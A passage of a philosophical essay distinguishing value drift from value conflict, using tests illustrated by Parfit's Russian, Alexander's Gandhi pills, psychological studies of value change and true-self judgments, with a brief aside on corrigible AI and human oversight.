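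So a process value avoids drift on questions the process can settle, but not on how to interpret the process itself. This is still an improvement, because Clara's family may face a hundred new questions about food before anything makes them doubt who belongs to the family. But the more open the process is to new ways of thinking, the more of its own rules it may have to revise. A parliament might keep nothing but its name if it replaced debate with a better method of finding the truth and then replaced voting too.

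In a comment collected in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that liking a certain process is a value in the full sense. He had earlier tried to separate what an agent aims at from the machinery it uses to aim, such as its way of making decisions, and he says that process values blur this distinction. They also mean that values can't be kept fixed just by moving them into the machinery. If an agent cares how it makes decisions, a change in how it wants to make them is a change in its values.

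An artificial mind could instead value a process that depends on people. A "corrigible" mind, for example, helps people to correct it. Benson-Tilsen describes such a mind as treating itself as somebody's flawed attempt to create a delegate. Even when a plan seemed good to it, it would accept that both the plan and its idea of "good" might be mistaken. It could then learn a great deal without deciding for itself what its discoveries meant for its values. But the people correcting it would have to decide, and they could judge its plans only if they understood some of what it had learned. If they learned enough to judge well, their own values might drift, and if they didn't, they would have to rely on the mind's advice without being able to check it.

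## Tests for telling drift from conflict

People who learned enough to judge a powerful mind's plans might find that their own values had drifted, or only that two of them had come into conflict. Their choices alone wouldn't show which. The definitions of drift and conflict suggest four further questions to ask about any change in what someone chooses:

- Information: would the earlier agent, given the later agent's information, choose as the later agent does?
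- Residue: is the old value still active, in regret or in a competing pull?
- Reversal: does the preference switch back when circumstances do?
- Endorsement: do the earlier and later selves approve of the change?

The information test screens out mere learning. The residue and reversal tests help separate drift from conflict. The endorsement test separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones, but it can't show whether any values have changed. Each test fails in some cases.

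### What each test detects and where it fails

If Clara's earlier self would have given up chicken as soon as someone told her how often the birds suffer, then by the information test Clara has only learned something. If the news would have made no difference, something besides her information must have changed.

This test fails for the letter that ended an outgoing person's taste for company. If the letter had come a year earlier, the person would have stopped going to parties a year earlier. So the earlier agent, given the later one's information, chooses as the later one does, even though a fundamental preference is gone. One could instead work out what the earlier values recommend in light of the news, without asking how the earlier person would have reacted to it. But this requires knowing what the earlier values were, and people who need the test are often unsure of that. The test cannot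 be carried out for a new parent, because a childless woman could get all of the parent's information only by becoming a parent.

An agent can also fail the information test without having drifted. If Clara has not settled whether hens or family meals matter more to her, she may eat the roast in March and refuse it in April with the same information.

The residue test is meant to catch such cases. If Clara refuses the roast but wishes she could have shared it, she still values eating with her family. If she can no longer see why it ever mattered, she has probably lost that value. But unease can also be a leftover habit. A woman who grew up keeping the Sabbath may feel uneasy about working on Saturdays decades after she stopped caring about the commandment, and she would gladly lose the feeling. People can also hold a value without noticing it. A man who hasn't thought about his home town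 for years may discover how much he cares about it when somebody proposes to flood the valley. And someone can still feel an old value while a new one develops, as when the music student was torn in November, so feeling torn doesn't rule out drift.

The reversal test works well when the circumstances give the agent a reason to choose differently. Clara eats the roast whenever her grandmother visits and refuses it otherwise, which suggests that she has held both values throughout. But suppose a drug makes a man indifferent to his children for as long as he takes it. His preferences also switch back when his circumstances do, yet he did stop caring about his children, so his values drifted twice. The test can also miss a conflict if the old circumstances never return. Someone torn between medicine and the theatre at eighteen may choose medicine, never get another chance at the theatre, and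 remain torn.

For the endorsement test, one has to ask both selves, and they may disagree:

| | Later self approves | Later self disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self approves | A student learns to love music | A trainee makes himself ruthless for his career and comes to hate it |
| Earlier self disapproves | A socialist grows rich and conservative | A gentle man turns cruel in prison and is ashamed |

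A change isn't necessarily good even if the agent approves of it both before and after. A man might join a cult hoping that it will remake him, and be delighted with the result, although his recruiters changed him mainly by depriving him of sleep. Disapproval doesn't show that a change is bad either, since a bigot may dread becoming tolerant.

### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

The socialist in the table resembles Parfit's young Russian, who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and he asks her to regard the loss of his ideals as the end of him. In middle age he inherits the land and asks for her consent to revoke the document, and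 she refuses.

The older man might say that he has learned how estates work, and that peasants with small plots would starve in a bad year. If the young man would have kept the land on hearing this, the older man has only learned something, and his wife is holding him to a mistake. But Parfit says only that the ideals fade, and the young man took precautions because he didn't expect to have good reasons for changing his mind.

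The older man may still be in conflict. If he is ashamed when he asks his wife to revoke the document, he probably still holds socialist values that conflict with his taste for comfort. If he would take up the cause again after losing his fortune, he may have been a socialist all along. Parfit's story suggests neither, so drift is the more natural reading. The young man disapproves of the change, and the older man presumably approves, since he wants to keep the land. The drift is therefore unendorsed from the young man's point of view, but this doesn't settle which of them his wife should listen to.

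Parfit thought she was right to refuse. On his view, a person's psychological connections to their past can weaken until it makes sense to speak of a new self. Only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, and the young socialist no longer exists to do so.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning would also free the older man. Parfit holds that nobody can bind someone else by making a promise, so if the older man is a new self, the young one had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has probably changed a lot in twenty years too, and if she is a new self, she never made the promise. Beck even argues that if losing his ideals amounts to the husband's death, she is his widow and not the wife whose consent the document requires.

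Beck also points out that the Russian doesn't lose all his memories, traits and other projects along with his socialism, and thinks he therefore keeps some right to release her. If the young man had ceased to exist, nobody's values would have drifted, and there would just be two men who disagreed about land. Since so much of him survives, it is more reasonable to say that one man's values changed.

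The tests give different patterns of answers for three other people:

| Person | Information | Residue | Reversal | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who obeyed God in order to do good, then lost her faith | With her later beliefs, her earlier self would also stop obeying | Perhaps some guilt | Would obey again if she believed again | Earlier self no, later self yes |
| A runner who drinks the night before a race | Her earlier self would still abstain | Regret in the morning | Back by Saturday | Neither self |
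| The music student in June | Impossible to carry out | Hardly any boredom left | Still listens after the class ends | Both selves |

The woman who lost her faith has kept her fundamental value, although her earlier self would have been horrified by the change. An earlier self's disapproval therefore isn't evidence of drift, and it makes sense to use the endorsement test only after the others. The runner was most likely in conflict, though her ranking of values could also have changed for a few hours and then changed back. The music student's values have drifted, and she would approve of the change both before and after it.

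### Approving every step but not the result

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), describes an agent who approves of each small change to his values and ends up with values he would never have agreed to at the start. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because as a pacifist he doesn't want people to die. Then he hears of another pill, which would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts this one, because with 99% of his pacifism he would be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the million dollars to charity.

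Suppose someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him one percentage point less pacifist. At every stage, he is willing to become up to five points less pacifist than he currently is. He starts out planning to take five pills and stop at 95%. But at 95%, he cares a little less about pacifism and is willing to go down to 90%. At 90%, he is willing to go down to 85%. After a hundred pills, he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill.

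Each stage in a series of changes can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Gandhi at 100% approves of Gandhi at 95%, who approves of Gandhi at 90%, but Gandhi at 100% doesn't approve of Gandhi at 90%. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that a person could idealise her values in small steps, with each stage approving the next. This suggestion has a serious problem, because a series of such steps could lead anywhere.

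Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit in advance to stopping at five pills. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Five pills would then be a "Schelling fence", a line that matters because he has committed to defending it. The Russian's document serves the same purpose. Gandhi needs the friend because, once he is at 95%, he would want to set a new fence at 90%.

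One could require the original agent to approve of the end result as well as each step. This would stop Gandhi from taking the pills, but it would also prevent much of ordinary growing up. A boy of eight may be disgusted to hear that he will one day enjoy kissing, but hardly anyone would let him veto the change. The difference is that the boy will learn something about kissing, while Gandhi's pills give him no reason to think better of murder.

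Alexander compares Gandhi to someone playing the computer game *Civilization* who means to go to bed at midnight but then decides to play for ten more minutes, since ten minutes' sleep will make little difference. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. Both men go wrong one small step at a time, but the tests give different results for them. The player is miserable at work the next day and wishes he had stopped, which suggests that he valued his sleep throughout. Gandhi has no regrets after his last pill, and he wouldn't become a pacifist again if the offers stopped.

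### Drift in a whole agent with unchanged parts

Whether something is drift or conflict sometimes depends on whether one is describing a whole agent or its parts. Suppose a father is deciding whether to stay at home or go away to paint. He has two concerns, his family and his art. He scores both options on each concern, gives each concern a weight, and adds up the weighted scores for each option.

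| Option | Score for family | Score for art | Total if family has weight 0.7 | Total if family has weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Go away to paint | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

At first the weight on family is 0.7, and he stays. Ten years later the weight has fallen to 0.3, and he leaves. His choice reverses when the weight drops below 0.5, where the options tie.

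The father as a whole has drifted, because he used to rank his family above his art and now has a lasting preference for his art. But the two concerns themselves haven't changed, since each option still gets the same score from each concern as before. Only their relative power over his choices has shifted.

Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, recalls Nicholas Rescher's 1967 classification of the ways a society's values can change. A society may gain or abandon values, spread them among more of its members, extend them to new things, or apply a different standard for living up to them. It may also "rescale" some values in relation to others. In these terms, the father has rescaled his values without gaining or abandoning any.

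A society's values can also change without any individual replacing an old value with a new one. In one of Nickel's examples, a teenager in 1990s California discovers the internet and comes to value open access to information, while his parents don't understand computers at all. If there are enough such teenagers, their society's values change.

The residue test can mislead in the father's case. He misses his children while he is painting because he still gives his family some weight. But he isn't in conflict in the strict sense, since he has a settled ranking both before and after the change. He would be in conflict if he had no settled weight, for example if he had always regarded every weight between 0.3 and 0.7 as permissible, as Levi describes. Both staying and leaving would then have been admissible for the whole ten years, and he could have stayed at first and later left without any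 change in his values.

His choice to leave fits either account, so we would have to look at his other choices. If the weight has moved to 0.3, he should favour art fairly consistently when it competes with his family, for example over money and holidays. If he never had a settled weight, he will probably favour art on some occasions and his family on others.

Describing the change in terms of parts helps anyone who hopes to undo it. The father still knows what is good about being at home, so a serious illness in the family might raise the weight again overnight. If his concern for his family had disappeared, he would have to rebuild it from nothing.

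### How conflicting values change over time

Psychologists who ask the same people about their values more than once have found a pattern much like the father's. Much of this work uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten kinds of value in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, often favour the same actions, while values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, often favour opposite ones. An employee whose boss asks for something objectionable can satisfy conformity by complying or self-direction by refusing, but not both.

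Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009), asked whether a person's values also change in line with this circle. They ran four studies:

| Participants | Number | Time between questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| School pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries | 811 | 9 months |
| Students at the University of Kent | 129 | About a year |
| Students at the University of Kent | 119 | 3 months |
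| Adults in New South Wales, aged 18 to 67 | 135 | About 2 years |

The researchers subtracted each person's first score for each value from their second, then examined which changes tended to occur together. In all four studies, the changes formed roughly the same circle as the values. When one value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to become slightly more important and opposed values less important. For instance, the pupils came on average to care more about power and achievement, and less about benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

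The circle fit the changes imperfectly, with its two main dimensions accounting for only 33% to 36% of the variation. Among the Kent students who answered again after three months, power and universalism both rose on average, although they are on opposite sides of the circle. The questionnaires also mostly measured how important a value was compared with the person's other values, so a rise in one score had to come with a fall somewhere else. Bardi and colleagues reply that the method didn't require the fall to be on the opposite side of the circle. That is a good answer, but relative scores still can't show whether someone cares less about obedience than she used to or only cares more about independence.

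Bardi and colleagues think that conflict explains the pattern. Someone who comes to value both conformity and self-direction more will feel torn every time her boss makes a dubious request. To escape this, she gradually cares less about one of the two values. If so, conflicts would often end in drift, as the music student's did.

A larger study supports the idea that conflict comes first. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, combined 13 samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 children and adolescents. Those whose values fitted the circle badly at the start changed their values more afterwards. The average correlation between poor fit and later change was between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers compared each child with the pattern in the child's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle.

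The correlations are modest, and Daniel and colleagues say they don't reveal the mechanism. A child who ticked boxes carelessly would seem to have incoherent values the first time and different values the second, without any conflict or drift. Misfit also includes rating two neighbouring values very differently in importance, which needn't feel like a conflict. The study makes it more plausible that conflict leads to drift, but researchers would need to ask children whether they felt torn.

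In the adult study, Bardi and colleagues also asked about events such as bereavement. People who had been through more of these events had values that changed more (a correlation of 0.25), while older people's values changed slightly less (−0.15). These correlations don't show whether the events taught people something or changed them in some other way, so the study doesn't settle the information test.

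Two questionnaires can't show a reversal either. A study by Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, cited by Bardi and colleagues, compared groups of people questioned at different times and found that security became more important after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then returned to its earlier level. By the reversal test, people may have cared about safety to the same degree throughout and thought about it more while they felt threatened. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as any change in questionnaire scores, so they would count the episode as two real changes. Their definition is convenient for research, but it doesn't distinguish a passing worry from a conversion.

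### Observers' values and the "true self"

In questionnaires, people answer questions about themselves, but in ordinary life they often judge whether someone else has changed or has only become who she "really" was. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) showed in three studies that people's own morals affect this judgment.

In the first, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way, such as switching from one type of computer to another. They were more likely to attribute the change to the person's true self, meaning the deepest part of their being, if it was morally good. In the second, 201 people judged changes that either liberals or conservatives would welcome, and tended to attribute a change to the true self if it matched their own politics.

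Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants traced 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones. For the political changes, participants rated how strongly they agreed that something deep within the person had *always* been calling that person to the new behaviour. The changes that liberals were expected to welcome included a greedy person becoming generous, and those that conservatives were expected to welcome included an atheist becoming religious.

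| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes (maximum 9) | Average rating of conservative changes (maximum 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Anyone who agrees that the person was always drawn to the new behaviour is in effect denying that the person gained a value. So a liberal and a conservative who read the same two sentences about an atheist's conversion may disagree about whether it was drift. The effect of politics was small in the original study and much larger in the replication, which suggests that it is real but of uncertain size. The descriptions were very short, so participants had little except their own values to judge by. They might have relied less on those values if they had known the person for years.

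Newman and colleagues' third study also looked at inner conflict. Some participants read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but thought on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but thought on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to count the man's belief as part of his true self only when it was accepting, and conservatives only when it was disapproving. If people identified the true self with considered belief, as Frankfurt and Watson might lead one to expect, both groups would have counted the belief in either case.

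A similar bias affects judgements about what a person values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses a man named Jim who believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an unwanted urge to discriminate. People tended to deny that he valued discrimination. When Jim instead believed in discrimination but gave in to an unwanted urge to treat people equally, they tended to say that he valued equality.

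This is awkward for the residue test, because an observer has to decide whether a leftover pull is a value or only a habit. If Clara misses the Sunday roast, her father may think this shows her real values, while her vegetarian friends blame her upbringing. The Russian's neighbours might say he has come to his senses. There can still be a fact about what each of them values, but evidence about what they would have chosen with more information, or did choose when circumstances changed back, should count for more than an observer's sense of who they really are.

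### Whether drift is a loss

An agent who cares about something usually has a reason to go on caring about it. Suppose Clara will help at the animal sanctuary for as long as she cares about hens, and each year there is a 10% chance that she will stop caring. She can expect to help for about ten years. If she could reduce the chance to 5%, perhaps by staying close to her vegetarian friends, she could expect to help for about twenty. Drifting into no longer caring about hens is a loss by her present values, whatever her later self thinks of it.

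Some people think it is confused to worry about value drift. They say the worry is that one might learn more and want something different, which would be good for anyone. People also acquired their present values from the circumstances they happened to live in, so it seems arbitrary to cling to those values when circumstances change.

The worry about learning is easier to answer. If Clara stopped helping at the sanctuary because she discovered that it mistreated its hens, she would pass the information test, and her earlier self would have no complaint. But people also stop caring without learning anything. Someone who moves to a rich city may be shocked by the homeless people outside expensive restaurants, and a year later walk past them without noticing. She has become used to the sight without discovering that poverty matters less than she thought.

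If she is troubled by her own indifference, she presumably still values what she used to feel strongly about. But losing the feeling matters, because feelings affect what people notice and do. If she also stops giving money, her unease does not help the poor. She may eventually lose the value too, if nothing reminds her of it.

The argument from circumstances is weaker, because it applies to every value. Clara's concern for hens has causes, but so would any value that replaced it, including a preference for going along with change. The causes alone therefore give her no reason to give up one value rather than another. She needs another value to judge it by, and that value will have causes too. This circularity is uncomfortable, but if she set aside every value that has causes, she would have none left to judge by.

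It doesn't follow that she should resist all drift. If she values being open to other ways of living, or suspects that some of her present values are mistaken, her own values give her a reason to put some of them at risk. The young Russian had no such doubts about his socialism. If he had, he would have wanted his wife to hear the older man's reasons before she refused.

### What makes a change of values legitimate

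Someone willing to let her values change still has to decide which changes to accept. Requiring her earlier self's approval would be too strict, because a bigot could then veto his own improvement. Her later self's approval is too weak a test, since even someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the change.

One alternative is to call a change legitimate if it came about because the agent was responding to reasons. This explains what is wrong with Gandhi's pills. The money gives him a reason to swallow them, but nothing gives him a reason to mind killing less. The test is harder to apply to a good upbringing, which McDowell noted doesn't work by argument, or to the music student, who had to bribe herself with chocolate.

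Another test is to ask whether the later agent would still approve of the change after learning exactly how it happened. The cult convert might turn against the cult if he learned that his recruiters had deliberately kept him awake, while the music student would only laugh about the chocolate. But the paperclip lover would still approve, provided the brainwashing had led to more paperclips.

Theories of moral progress judge a change by its results, and usually concern whole societies. Nickel describes two kinds. Realists hold that people make progress when their values come closer to universal moral truths. Philip Kitcher holds that they make progress when their values become more acceptable to dissidents in an "ideal conversation", and that lasting disagreement about serious matters is a sign that they haven't made progress.

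One can extend both ideas to the Russian. A realist would have to know whether he really owes the land to the peasants. If he does, giving up socialism was a change for the worse, however contented he is. On Kitcher's approach, one would ask whether the older man could give everyone affected, including the peasants, a justification for keeping the estates. He would probably find that difficult, so his wife may have had a better reason to refuse him than her promise.

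The realist's answer is more definite than Kitcher's, but the true-self experiments suggest that people would readily mistake their own morals for universal ones. Kitcher's approach at least considers the peasants' views, but it requires someone to decide what makes a conversation ideal, including how much the landowner and the peasants must know and who may speak for people not yet born. People with different values are likely to decide this differently.
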